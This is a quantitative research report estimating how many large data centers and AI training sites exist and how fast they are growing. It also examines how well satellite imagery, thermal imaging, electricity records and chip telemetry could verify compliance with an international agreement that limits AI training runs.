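Scaling Pilz and Heim's 140 large data centers by the growth in electricity use gave about 260 sites above 100 MW of facility power. A newer estimate of total capacity lets us check this without guessing the average load. City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the world's data centers had a capacity of 84 GW in 2025. If half of that capacity is at sites above 100 MW, and these sites average 200 MW, there are 210 of them.

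The 84 GW figure may be too low. S&P Global (2026) reports that hyperscale, leased and cryptocurrency-mining sites in the United States received about 64.4 GW of grid power in 2025, including power for cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government estimate of about 10.3 GW for known cryptocurrency mines in the country, which leaves about 54 GW for data centers. The United States had 54 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity at the end of 2024. If it has the same share of all data center capacity, the world total is about 100 GW and the same calculation gives 250 sites.

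These counts are based on facility power. With a typical overhead of 25 percent, a site needs 125 MW of facility power to supply 100 MW to its computers. If sizes follow the curve described below, about a quarter of the 250 sites have less than 125 MW, leaving about 180.

The 10 MW figure is less reliable because it rests mainly on Pilz and Heim's rough estimate for medium-sized data centers. Their estimates add up to 540 sites above 10 MW in 2023. The same growth would bring that to 1,000 now, or about 900 after allowing for overhead.

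A US inventory gives a rough check. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026) counts 662 operating campuses. In June, Cleanview (2026) listed 751 operating data centers with an average capacity of 42 MW. If half to two-thirds of the 662 campuses exceed 10 MW, and the United States has 40 to 54 percent of the world's sites above that size, then the world has 600 to 1,100 of them.

For 1 GW, the first column should include groups of ordinary data centers that are close together and share an operator. Based on Synergy Research Group's shares, hyperscalers have about 40 GW of the 84 GW, including about 7 GW in Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing. An operator with a seventh of that 7 GW within 10 kilometers would have a gigawatt site, even if none of its buildings were unusually large. Nobody has published a count of such groups.

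The first column excludes cryptocurrency mines, although their owners can convert them. The mining company Core Scientific, for example, rebuilt a site in Dalton, Georgia, to hold CoreWeave's AI chips. Known American mines total 10.3 GW, so they could add at most about 100 sites of 100 MW.

### AI sites missing from the tracker

Epoch AI's 99 listed sites have 15.7 GW of IT power and an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If they also have 46 percent of the power, AI sites have 34.1 GW in total, including 18.4 GW at unlisted sites. The number of unlisted sites depends on their average size and on the list's true share of capacity, which has a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

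| Coverage | Unlisted IT power | Unlisted sites at 100 MW each | Unlisted sites at 50 MW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 4.2 GW | 42 | 83 |
| 46% | 18.4 GW | 184 | 368 |
| 30% | 36.6 GW | 366 | 733 |

The calculation assumes that listed and unlisted sites do the same amount of computing per megawatt, which seems roughly right on average. In the tracker data republished by Globaia, the listed sites had 13.9 million H100e and 13.3 GW in September, or about 1,050 H100e per MW. The estimated ratio for the world's whole stock of AI chips was about the same.

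Compute per megawatt differs widely between sites, mostly because of the age and type of their chips. xAI's 17 MW cluster in Atlanta, which has H100s and some older A100s, has about 660 H100e per MW. The 28 MW site in Dalton, which has newer B300s, has about 1,150 H100e per MW. Unlisted sites probably have older chips on average, because the tracker mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later.

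The unlisted sites also include most of China's. If China has 10 percent of the AI chips in use, about 3 million H100e are at unlisted Chinese sites. Those chips would need about 3 GW at the listed sites' average efficiency, but more than 6 GW at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site. Using Horinger's efficiency for the Chinese chips would alone raise the estimate of unlisted power from 18 GW to about 21 or 22 GW.

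The listed sites average 159 MW, but unlisted ones are probably much smaller, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out American sites planned to stay below 100 MW and finds small sites harder to locate. Data centers under construction suggest more typical sizes. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold 2026) reports that 831 sites totaling 23.1 GW were under construction in September 2025, an average of 28 MW. The average was 55 MW in the Americas and 11 MW elsewhere. These projects include data centers without AI chips, which may be smaller than AI sites.

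China may be an exception, since the list can miss large sites there for lack of public documents. The five operating Chinese sites on the list average 175 MW.

The combined table divides the 18.4 GW as follows:

- 6 GW is at sites above 100 MW. At an average of 150 MW, that is 40 sites.
- 10 GW is at sites between 10 and 100 MW. At an average of 25 MW, that is 400 sites.
- The remaining 2.4 GW is at sites below 10 MW.

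Adding the listed sites, roughly 50 above 100 MW and 80 above 10 MW, gives totals of 90 and 520. The split by size is a guess. Applying the same proportions to the two ends of the coverage interval gives 180 to 960 sites above 10 MW. The range for sites above 100 MW, 40 to 150, also allows for the listed sites whose power is uncertain.

### Extrapolating from the sizes of listed sites

A size distribution could replace some of this guesswork. In many collections of things that vary greatly in size, such as cities, the number above a given size follows a power law:

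number above size S = number above 100 MW × (100 MW / S)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly the number of sites rises as the size threshold falls. The tracker has about 50 operating sites above 100 MW, 11 above 300 MW and two above 1 GW. Both steps, from 100 to 300 MW and from 300 MW to 1 GW, give an α of about 1.4. If the same α held down to 10 MW, there would be 25 times as many sites above 10 MW as above 100 MW, or about 1,250.

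This result is very sensitive to the exponent α. With only 50 sites, the standard error of α is about 0.2, and changing α by that much in either direction gives between 800 and 2,000 sites. Sites missing from the list also affect the estimate. If there are really 90 AI sites above 100 MW but still only 11 above 300 MW, α rises to 1.9 and the formula gives more than 7,000 sites above 10 MW.

The world's supply of AI chips rules out the larger figure of 7,000 sites, which would need well over 100 GW, about four times what all AI chips sold so far can use. With 1,250 sites, those between 10 and 100 MW would total about 26 GW, which is more than the 18.4 GW estimated for unlisted sites of every size. The 26 GW total would be consistent with that estimate only if the tracker's coverage were a little under 40 percent, which is possible.

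As size decreases, the number of sites therefore probably rises more slowly below 100 MW than above it. Pilz and Heim's figures for all data centers support this, rising less than fourfold from 100 MW down to 10 MW. A better fit would use a curve that can flatten, such as a lognormal distribution, and require its total power to match the chip supply. It would also need a complete list of the sites between 10 and 100 MW in at least one region, to show where the curve bends.

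Koopmanschap and Barten could only place the number of data centers above roughly 1 MW between 1,325 and 30,000, because Pilz and Heim gave no figure for that size. A power law drawn through Pilz and Heim's figure of 540 data centers above 10 MW and the middle of their range for those above 0.1 MW gives about 3,000. Because 1 MW lies between those two sizes, this estimate is safer than one extrapolated beyond them.

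### Comparing two independent lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many in a second catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two lists of data centers:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of sites on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total, including sites on neither list. Suppose the first list has 60 sites, the second has 50, and 30 are on both. The second list then contains half of the sites on the first. If it also contains half of all sites, the total is 100. The two lists together contain 80 different sites, so about 20 are on neither. With lists this short, chance alone can easily move the estimate by 16 sites in either direction.

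The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a site no more likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the same news reports violate this assumption, because a site in the news tends to be on both lists and an obscure site on neither. If the overlap in the example were 40 instead of 30, the estimate would fall to 75 sites, and the lists would appear to have missed only five.

Size has a similar effect, even if the compilers work separately. In the following example, each list contains 90 percent of the large sites and 20 percent of the small ones.

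| | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 40 | 36 | 32.4 | 40 |
| Small sites | 60 | 12 | 2.4 | 60 |
| All sites in one calculation | 100 | 48 | 34.8 | 66 |

A single calculation across all sizes misses a third of the 100 sites, while calculating each size class separately gives the right total. Analysts should therefore divide the lists by size, and probably by country too, before comparing them.

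The existing lists are far from independent. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both use permits and satellite images. Cleanview relies on state environmental permits, the websites of developers and hyperscalers, and investor presentations, according to Construction Dive (2026). A site with a public permit has a good chance of appearing on all three. Comparing the lists would still give a useful minimum for the total, as long as the analyst matched the entries correctly. If one list has an entry for a campus and another has entries for its buildings, failed matches would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

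A more independent second list could come from grid-connection records, or from searching every satellite image of a region without first consulting the news. But no pair of lists can account for sites that could not appear on either, such as a well-disguised building without public permits, and only the chip totals limit how many of those there could be.

### Why published totals differ so much

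Published counts of data centers range from about a hundred to tens of thousands, and they can all be right because they count different things.

| Published total | What it counts | Minimum size | Must have AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | sites worldwide, some unfinished (Epoch AI) | about 100 MW when finished, lower outside the US | yes |
| 140 | data centers worldwide in 2023 (Pilz and Heim) | 100 MW | no |
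| over 500 | GPU clusters worldwide (Epoch AI) | 1% of the largest cluster at the time | yes |
| 662 | operating campuses in the US (Cleanview) | none given | no |
| 1,360 | hyperscale data centers worldwide (Synergy Research Group) | none given | no |
| 1,571 | operating buildings in the US (Cleanview) | none given | no |
| 5,239 | US buildings, including planned ones (Cleanview) | none given | no |
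| 10,000 to 30,000 | data centers worldwide in 2023 (Pilz and Heim) | 0.1 MW | no |

The count depends most on the size threshold. In Pilz and Heim's paper, lowering the threshold from 100 MW to 0.1 MW multiplies the count for the same year by 70 to 200.

Whether a count uses buildings or campuses matters less but is easier to overlook. Cleanview counts the same operating data centers as 1,571 buildings or 662 campuses, an average of 2.4 buildings per campus. The campus count is the relevant one for a search that treats neighboring buildings as one site.

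Restricting the count to data centers with AI chips roughly halves it at 10 and 100 MW, according to the combined table. The reduction is probably larger among the smallest data centers, most of which are server rooms and small commercial buildings.

Some totals also include data centers that don't exist yet. Of Cleanview's 5,239 buildings, 3,064 are only planned and 604 are under construction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for data centers above 100 MW in the first half of 2026. Adding them to the 180 existing sites would lengthen the candidate list by almost half, although few if any could host a training run today.

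Finally, a total can grow because its compilers find data centers that already existed. According to Construction Dive, the number of operating US projects on Cleanview's list rose by 124 percent between March 16 and August 24, 2026. Developers could not have more than doubled the number of operating data centers in the country in five months, so most of the increase must come from better coverage or a change in how Cleanview counts.

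## How fast is the number of candidates growing?

The number of AI sites with at least 100 MW of IT power probably more than doubled in the year to September 2026. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, it rose from 15 to 46. The number of large data centers of all kinds is growing much more slowly, by perhaps 15 to 20 percent a year. The number of sites with at least a fifth of the largest site's power has stopped growing.

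### New sites and newly found sites

Epoch AI's tracker started in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, and had 99 a year later. Most of that increase came from a wider search. The data that Globaia republished in September 2026 include an opening date for each stage of each site. Based on those dates, at least 40 of the sites on the September list were already operating with 10 MW or more when the tracker launched, and 69 were ten months later. Over those ten months, the list grew more than sixfold, from 13 to 86 sites, but the number of operating sites grew by only about 70 percent.

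The same data include a monthly series in which total IT power rises from 5.3 GW in September 2025 to 13.3 GW a year later. This series overstates past power because it spreads a building's power over the months before it opens. For example, Meta's site in Los Lunas, New Mexico, opened in March 2026, but the series includes 60 MW for it in September 2025. Counting only buildings that had opened gives 4.1 GW for that month, so the power of the listed sites grew 3.2-fold in a year.

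Worldwide growth was slower than that. The tracker mostly leaves out older data centers, so its counts are least complete for the earliest dates, which makes growth look faster than it was. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 21 GW of IT power, and those sold by September 2026 needed about 38 GW, a growth rate of about 2.2-fold a year.

### Year-by-year counts

The table below counts the operating sites on the September list by opening date. The last row uses the computing capacity needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

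| Operating sites with at least | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 6 | 20 | 43 | 69 |
| 100 MW | 0 | 6 | 23 | 46 |
| 300 MW | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 160,000 H100e | 0 | 0 | 11 | 34 |

The number of sites above 100 MW doubled about every six months in 2025 and took eight months to double in 2026. The number able to perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days grew faster, tripling in those eight months, because new chips do more computing per megawatt. Under an agreement with a fixed FLOP limit, the number of candidates therefore grows faster than the number of sites above a fixed power threshold.

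Of the 23 sites that passed 100 MW between January and September 2026, 14 opened that year. The other nine were smaller sites that expanded. Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, for example, went from 53 to 368 MW after a warehouse was converted. A monitor who looked only for construction at new locations would have missed more than a third of the new candidates.

The September 2026 column is the least certain. For at least ten of the 23 sites, Epoch AI estimated the opening date from the state of construction in earlier images. If ten of them opened late, the count above 100 MW would be 36 instead of 46.

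The count also depends on how Epoch AI divides neighboring campuses. It lists three campuses of the data center company QTS near Richmond, Virginia, as separate sites, although they are within about a kilometer of each other. Under the definition of a site used here, they would form one site of 562 MW. The count above 100 MW would fall to 44, and the count above 300 MW would rise to 11.

### Growth of the largest site

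Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth per year), and the record for computing capacity every 7 months (3.3-fold growth per year).

The latest figures fit the trend in computing capacity. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 in late November 2026, a 15-fold increase in 27 months, or a doubling every 7 months. Power has grown a little more slowly than the published trend. The increase from 237 MW at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 implies a doubling about every 12 months.

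*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 study of GPU clusters, found slower growth over a longer period. Since 2019, the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months and their power needs every year. If power needs had kept doubling yearly, the leading system would have gone from 300 MW in March 2025 to about 950 MW by November 2026, roughly three-quarters of Colossus 2's actual power.

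The record rises in jumps rather than smoothly. Colossus 2 went from 490 MW in April 2026 to 946 MW in June.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

With a fixed limit in FLOP, the size threshold never rises. An agreement could instead cover only training runs close to the largest that anyone can perform, in which case the threshold would rise with the size of the largest site.

The next table uses one fifth of the largest site's power as the threshold. With the same chips, a site of that size would take 15 months to finish a run that the largest site could finish in three. The figure for late November combines Colossus 2's current size with September data for most other sites. The last row follows Epoch AI's construction schedule.

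| Date | Largest site (MW) | One fifth of that (MW) | Sites at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 95 | 19 | 6 |
| January 2025 | 237 | 47 | 16 |
| January 2026 | 626 | 125 | 22 |
| September 2026 | 946 | 189 | 24 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 | 249 | about 13 |
| September 2027 (scheduled) | 1,531 | 306 | about 18 |

The count rose until September and then fell by almost half in under three months. When Colossus 2 expanded, the threshold rose from 189 to 249 MW, and 11 of the 24 sites were between those two values. The early counts are too low because the list is missing many data centers of 19 or 47 MW, so the true number may have been falling since 2024.

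This count stays small because site sizes follow a power law. The number of sites with at least a fifth of the largest site's power is about 5^α, where α is the power law's exponent. That gives about 10 sites with the tracker's exponent of 1.4 and about 21 with an exponent of 1.9, regardless of how large the largest site is.

The same law explains why the number of sites above a fixed threshold grows so steeply. If every site doubles in size, the number above 100 MW grows by a factor of 2^1.4, or 2.6. If sites double every 10 months, the number grows 3.2-fold per year, close to the tripling on Epoch AI's list.

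A moving threshold keeps the list of candidates short, but only by excluding sites that were large enough to matter a year or two earlier. Papillion had the most power of any listed site at the start of 2025. By late November 2026, its 237 MW was below the threshold, although the site can still perform every training run it could before.

### Growth of data centers in general

The number of sites with enough power, with or without AI chips, is growing more slowly. Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale data centers rose by about 14 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. The estimates of 140 large data centers in 2023 and 210 to 250 now, all based on facility power, imply growth of 13 to 19 percent a year.

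This growth will probably accelerate, because AI sites have become a large part of the total. If the number of AI sites above 100 MW doubled in a year from roughly 90, and all the new ones were in new buildings, the total would rise 50 percent, from 180 to 270. The increase would be smaller if some were converted from existing data centers, which are already counted.

### Sites under construction

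Epoch AI's September schedule gives a minimum for growth over the coming year. About 14 more of the listed sites should pass 100 MW by September 2027, bringing the total to about 60. The number above 300 MW should double to 20. The number with at least 1 GW should rise from two now to seven by mid-2028, as Goodnight in Texas, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, and Fairwater Wisconsin reach that size.

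The total of 60 is probably too low, because it includes only sites that Epoch AI had found by September. New buildings typically take about two years from land clearing to operation, so most of the large new sites of 2027 are already visible from above. Converting an existing building can be much faster. Work to turn a former Electrolux factory into Colossus 1 began in April 2024, and the first large training run there started less than four months later.

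The schedule's dates may also be too early. When it launched the tracker, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The table compares those forecasts with later data. It assumes facility power is 1.3 times IT power, except at Abilene, where Epoch AI has a separate estimate for each building.

| Site | Forecast for passing 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
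| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | about 830 MW in November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | about 830 MW in November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | about November 2026 |

Three of the five sites reached 1 GW two to four months late, and the other two are still below it. Fairwater Wisconsin's first building opened in April 2026, a month later than forecast, but the completion date for the whole site has moved from September 2027 to May 2028, partly because Microsoft now plans more buildings. If other sites are delayed by a similar amount, the number of sites above 100 MW will reach 60 around the end of 2027 rather than in September.

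### Proposed sites

Announcements suggest much larger growth than construction does. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts 377 proposals for data centers above 100 MW between 2021 and 2025. Their planned power totals 306 GW, three to four times the estimated capacity of all existing data centers.

The proposals are growing in size faster than in number. The 250 proposed from 2021 to 2024 average 500 MW, while the 127 proposed in 2025 average more than 1,400 MW. If companies built them as planned, the number of gigawatt sites would grow faster than the number of 100 MW sites.

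Uptime Institute expects companies to build half of the proposed data centers, and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that the world will use 25 percent of the planned power, or about 77 GW. This calculation leaves out data centers that open but stay smaller than planned. If those data centers reached half their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5 percent, or about 115 GW.

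The share of proposed data centers that companies build at all matters more for counting candidates. If they build half of the 377 proposed, about 190 will open. By January 2026, only 12 percent of the proposals from 2021 to 2024, or about 30, had a first phase in operation, which leaves about 160 to open. If those opened over five years and all had at least 100 MW of IT power, the present list of 180 sites would grow by about 14 percent a year. That is close to the past growth rate of large data centers, but it excludes later proposals, including the 84 from the first half of 2026.

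Meta's Hyperion shows how far a site can be from its announced size. Uptime Institute lists the proposal at 7,000 MW, but Epoch AI expects it to have 1,676 MW of IT power in January 2028 and has found no concrete evidence that Meta will reach even its stated 5,000 MW there.

### Grid connections, equipment and money

A finished data center cannot run until it has power. At one of the QTS campuses near Richmond, the first two buildings looked complete in January 2024, but their substation was still under construction, and Epoch AI dates their opening to February 2025. Two-thirds of the data centers proposed in 2025 would rely on the grid alone, and Uptime Institute expects this dependence to restrict expansion. Running every data center proposed in North America at full capacity would consume a third of the continent's electricity, while running a quarter of that capacity would consume 8.4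 percent.

Some developers avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own power. Colossus 2 uses gas turbines, and two gas power plants are planned for Prometheus. The seven largest proposals on Uptime Institute's list would together have 45 GW of on-site power. If this becomes common, the grid will be less of a limit on the number of sites, and grid-connection records will be a less complete source for finding them.

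Equipment can also delay a site. At Google's site in Cedar Rapids, about half of the first building's backup generators were in place at the end of December 2025, and still only about half by mid-April 2026. The images do not show whether the generators were late or Google had other reasons to wait.

Money is a less immediate limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. As a group, they would then have to use savings, borrow or find partners. But in August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the next limit on growth.

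### A limit on total growth

Pilz and Heim judged in 2023 that the world's total data center capacity probably could not grow by more than 40 percent a year. Total growth has stayed below that limit so far, although AI capacity alone has grown much faster. Data centers' average power use rose by about 8 GW in 2025, which corresponds to 16 GW of new capacity at 50 percent load. If total capacity was 84 GW by the end of the year, as BloombergNEF estimates, it grew by about 24 percent.

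Growth in 2026 is closer to the limit. The AI chips sold in the first nine months of the year need about 17 GW of IT power. At that rate, a full year's chips would need about 23 GW, or 28 GW with cooling and other overhead. These chips alone would increase the existing capacity of 84 to 100 GW by 28 to 33 percent. The actual increase could be smaller, because some chips replace older equipment and others aren't installed for months because their building isn't ready.

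If the power needed for AI chips doubled again in 2027, it would add about 55 GW of facility power to a total of 112 to 128 GW, an increase of 43 to 49 percent. So either AI's power use will grow more slowly in 2027, or Pilz and Heim's limit is too low. Growth in computing capacity might slow less than growth in power, because chips keep becoming more efficient.

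## How well can outside observation tell one large site from another?

Outside observers can usually recognize a data center above 10 MW in a satellite image. They have trouble telling whether it contains AI chips, and almost nothing they can measure distinguishes forbidden training from permitted work. Even for recognizing a data center, the easiest of these tasks, the available results include a sensitivity but no false positive rate.

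### Data center or other building?

In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit for satellite detection on this test. They acknowledge that it is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They do not report how many sites the sample contained or how often the program misclassified other buildings as data centers.

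The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images can find unknown data centers, and considers such images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, because a program would need many training images and would have to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's result does not contradict this, because recognizing a data center in an image of the right place is much easier than finding that place among all the buildings in a country.

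Research on other industries gives a rough idea of what automated detection can achieve. *FusionNet* (2025) identified cement plants in China with 90.6 percent accuracy, using infrared Landsat 8 satellite images. But accuracy combines missed plants and false alarms in one number. If only 10 percent of the test images showed cement plants, a program that never flagged anything would be 90 percent accurate. Cement plants are also probably easier to detect than data centers. The most useful images were in shortwave infrared, which picks up very hot surfaces and minerals such as limestone, and data centers have neither.

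### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose researchers try a flag on n innocent sites and it marks none of them. The true false positive rate, f, may still be well above zero, because a flag that is sometimes wrong can get through a short test by luck. The chance of that is (1 − f)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5 percent, which leaves rates up to about

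f = 3/n

This is called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Innocent sites tested without a false flag | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule slightly overstates the limit for the smallest tests, so the table gives the exact value. One false flag in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

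The same reasoning applies to sensitivity. If Clymer's sample had 30 sites above 10 MW, the program could miss up to 10 percent of such sites. If the sample had 10, the program could miss up to 26 percent. The four misses below 10 MW are also weak evidence, because a program that finds 53 percent of small data centers would miss four in a row about 5 percent of the time.

For the largest sites, there may never be enough cases to prove a low false positive rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent requires testing about 300 innocent sites without an error, but the world has only about 180 data centers with more than 100 MW of IT power, and only about 90 of those have that much power for AI chips. Testing the same sites every month would not produce independent observations, since a method that misclassifies a building in May will probably misclassify it again in June. Buildings that share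 a standard design also provide less information than the same number of buildings with different designs.

A search for undeclared buildings has plenty of test cases but needs a much lower false positive rate. The United States alone has millions of commercial buildings. A method that made no errors in a test on 3,000 of them could still produce 1,000 false flags per million.

These tests use data centers whose owners were not hiding them, and deliberate concealment would lower the sensitivity.

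### Cooling equipment at different sizes

The size limit in Clymer's results matches a change in cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared surveys of American commercial buildings with the equipment that data centers of three sizes typically need.

| IT power | Typical cooling equipment | Other US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | rows of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, and 43% of larger ones |
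| 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers, but these have 19% of the floor space |
| 0.1 MW | small outdoor condensers | 43% have packaged air conditioning of similar size |

A 10 MW AI data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and buildings of that size rarely have cooling towers, which usually become economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A data center's towers stand on the ground in tall rows, unlike the small units on some office roofs. The site is conspicuous because it has a lot of cooling equipment for such a small building.

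Cooling towers alone aren't enough to identify data centers in a nationwide search. Since 3 percent of small buildings have one, flagging them all would mark 30,000 of every million. An analyst could rule out many of these by the size and arrangement of the towers, but nobody has published how many would remain. Cooling towers are even less useful for picking out large data centers, because 43 percent of all large buildings have one. To recognize a large data center, observers also need to look for generators and a substation.

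At 1 MW, the cooling equipment no longer looks out of proportion to the building. Removing 1 MW of heat takes about 280 tons of cooling, the unit American manufacturers use, and a single air-cooled chiller can provide a few hundred tons. The data center therefore needs only one or two large chillers on the roof or beside the building, as do many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Central chillers are no more common among all commercial buildings than cooling towers are among small ones, but one or two chillers are a normal amount of equipment for such a building, unlike a row of cooling towers.

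Aerial photographs show more detail than satellite images, but they do not solve this problem because they still show only the outside of the building. A state can also refuse to let aircraft fly over the site.

### Other large users of electricity

Electricity records capture any customer with a high, steady load. At 10 MW, cryptocurrency mines are the most numerous sites with a published count that resemble data centers in these records. In 2024, the US government counted 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, compared with 42 MW for the operating American data centers on Cleanview's list. The count is out of date because some owners have opened new mines and others have converted theirs to AI data centers.

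Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, hospitals and other steady loads without counting them, but satellite images can rule out many of these sites. A paper mill has piles of wood, and a hospital has many separate buildings and a large public parking area. A monitor could check such sites once and then leave them off its list of candidates.

Mines are harder to rule out than paper mills because they resemble data centers in images as well as in electricity records. Combining the two kinds of evidence therefore helps less with mines. A mine that is mistaken for a data center in one is more likely to be mistaken for one in the other, so multiplying the two false positive rates would underestimate the combined rate.

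At 1 MW, hotels, supermarkets with many refrigerators, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also have steady loads. A data center drawing 0.1 MW uses a normal amount of power for a mid-sized business, and the United States has millions of those.

### Thermal images

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising, because computing equipment gives off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since their chips and cooling run constantly. This would require images from several times of day, including at night.

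Recent examples suggest that thermal images can show whether a data center is running. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, the monitoring company SynMax describes flying a drone with a thermal camera over a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Cooling units already covered the roof, but all of them were cold, so the company concluded that the building was not yet in use. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the satellite company SatVu advertises a similar service from orbit, including detecting a data center's first day of operation.

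Thermal images from orbit are much less detailed than the photographs used to count cooling units. Each pixel in SatVu's images is 3.5 meters wide, so one of the 5.5-meter fans at Google's Omaha site would cover about two pixels. That may be enough to show which groups of cooling units and which substations are warm. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signs to be visible at this resolution but leaves testing to future research.

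Heat does not show what kind of computing produces it. SatVu (2025) demonstrated its technology with a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest in the United States, which the company calls a data center. The image shows active cooling systems and substations, as an image of an AI data center would, so the mine would be a false positive for a monitor looking for AI training.

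### AI or ordinary data center?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Power and heat measurements have the same problem, because 100 MW of web servers gives off as much heat as 100 MW of AI chips.

An observer who relied on power or heat alone would therefore have to treat every large data center as an AI site. The sensitivity and the false positive rate would both be 100 percent. By the estimates above, about half of the flagged sites would not be AI sites, whether the threshold was 10 MW or 100 MW.

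The best visible clue that a building houses AI servers is how much cooling it has for its size. Ordinary cabinets draw only about a tenth as much power as recent AI ones, so if each cabinet took up the same floor space, a 10 MW hall would need about 20,000 square meters for ordinary servers but 2,000 for AI servers. Epoch AI used this clue to identify the AI zones of Huawei's Horinger campus.

Judging a site by its visible cooling equipment can lead observers to overlook AI computing or overestimate it. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, and some H100s use air cooling, so the buildings that house them may resemble ordinary data centers. Conversely, owners sometimes install extra cooling for later expansion, and a dense hall may hold conventional scientific computers.

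Epoch AI's tracker does not provide an error rate for this distinction either, because its researchers usually know from announcements or other documents that a site is for AI before they study the images. To measure the error rate, researchers would have to show analysts images of both kinds of data center without names or locations, then compare their answers with the owners' records. Even if the analysts identified 30 ordinary data centers without a mistake, their false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 10 percent.

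*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking AI chips from the factory over searching for data centers, partly because large sites are hard to tell apart from the outside.

### Training or other work?

Measurements inside a data center show that training differs physically from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings per second from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, while the chips trained models, ran finished models, mined cryptocurrency or did other work. A program then learned to recognize training from these readings.

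When nobody tried to disguise the work, the program was 98.2 percent accurate. It identified 98.9 percent of training and wrongly marked 3.06 percent of other work as training. Five seconds of readings were almost as good as 30.

These results probably overstate how well outside observation would work. Rahman and Tajdari had readings from each chip, on machines with no more than eight chips. Someone outside a large data center can at best measure the combined power of thousands of chips and their cooling, often with several customers' work mixed together. Accuracy also fell, but stayed above 90 percent, when the program was trained on one data center chip model and tested on another. All the chips were Nvidia's, so the test did not cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend.

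Power use alone gives some indication of whether a site is doing training or inference. A 2023 study of Microsoft's data centers by Patel and colleagues, cited by Rahman and Tajdari, found systematic differences between the power patterns of the two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which training uses 40 percent of the chips' capacity on average and inference uses 20 percent. But a site that does both will fall somewhere in between, and an observer cannot calculate utilization from power draw without knowing exactly which chips the site has.

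It is easier to rule out a site from its energy records than to identify a violation. Wasil and colleagues propose using a data center's energy use to estimate how many operations it has performed. A training run of 10^27 FLOP at 40 percent utilization needs about 300 gigawatt-hours of IT energy with Colossus 2's chips, or 250 with the most efficient chips in Epoch AI's tracker. Spreading the run over more time does not reduce the energy needed by much. So a site that has used only 100 gigawatt-hours since an agreement began cannot have completed such a run by itself, even allowing generously for better utilization.

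This check rules out very little at lower compute limits. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 2.5 gigawatt-hours with the most efficient chips, which a 10 MW site uses in ten and a half days. Wasil and colleagues also warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

### Permitted or forbidden training?

A training run's legality does not affect how much heat it produces or how much power it uses. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one that companies may use to experiment on, train and run models, so its list does not show what a particular site is doing. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI also cautions that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much.

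A flag that recognizes training will also mark innocent sites where lawful training is under way. Its false positive rate is

f = q × a + (1 − q) × b

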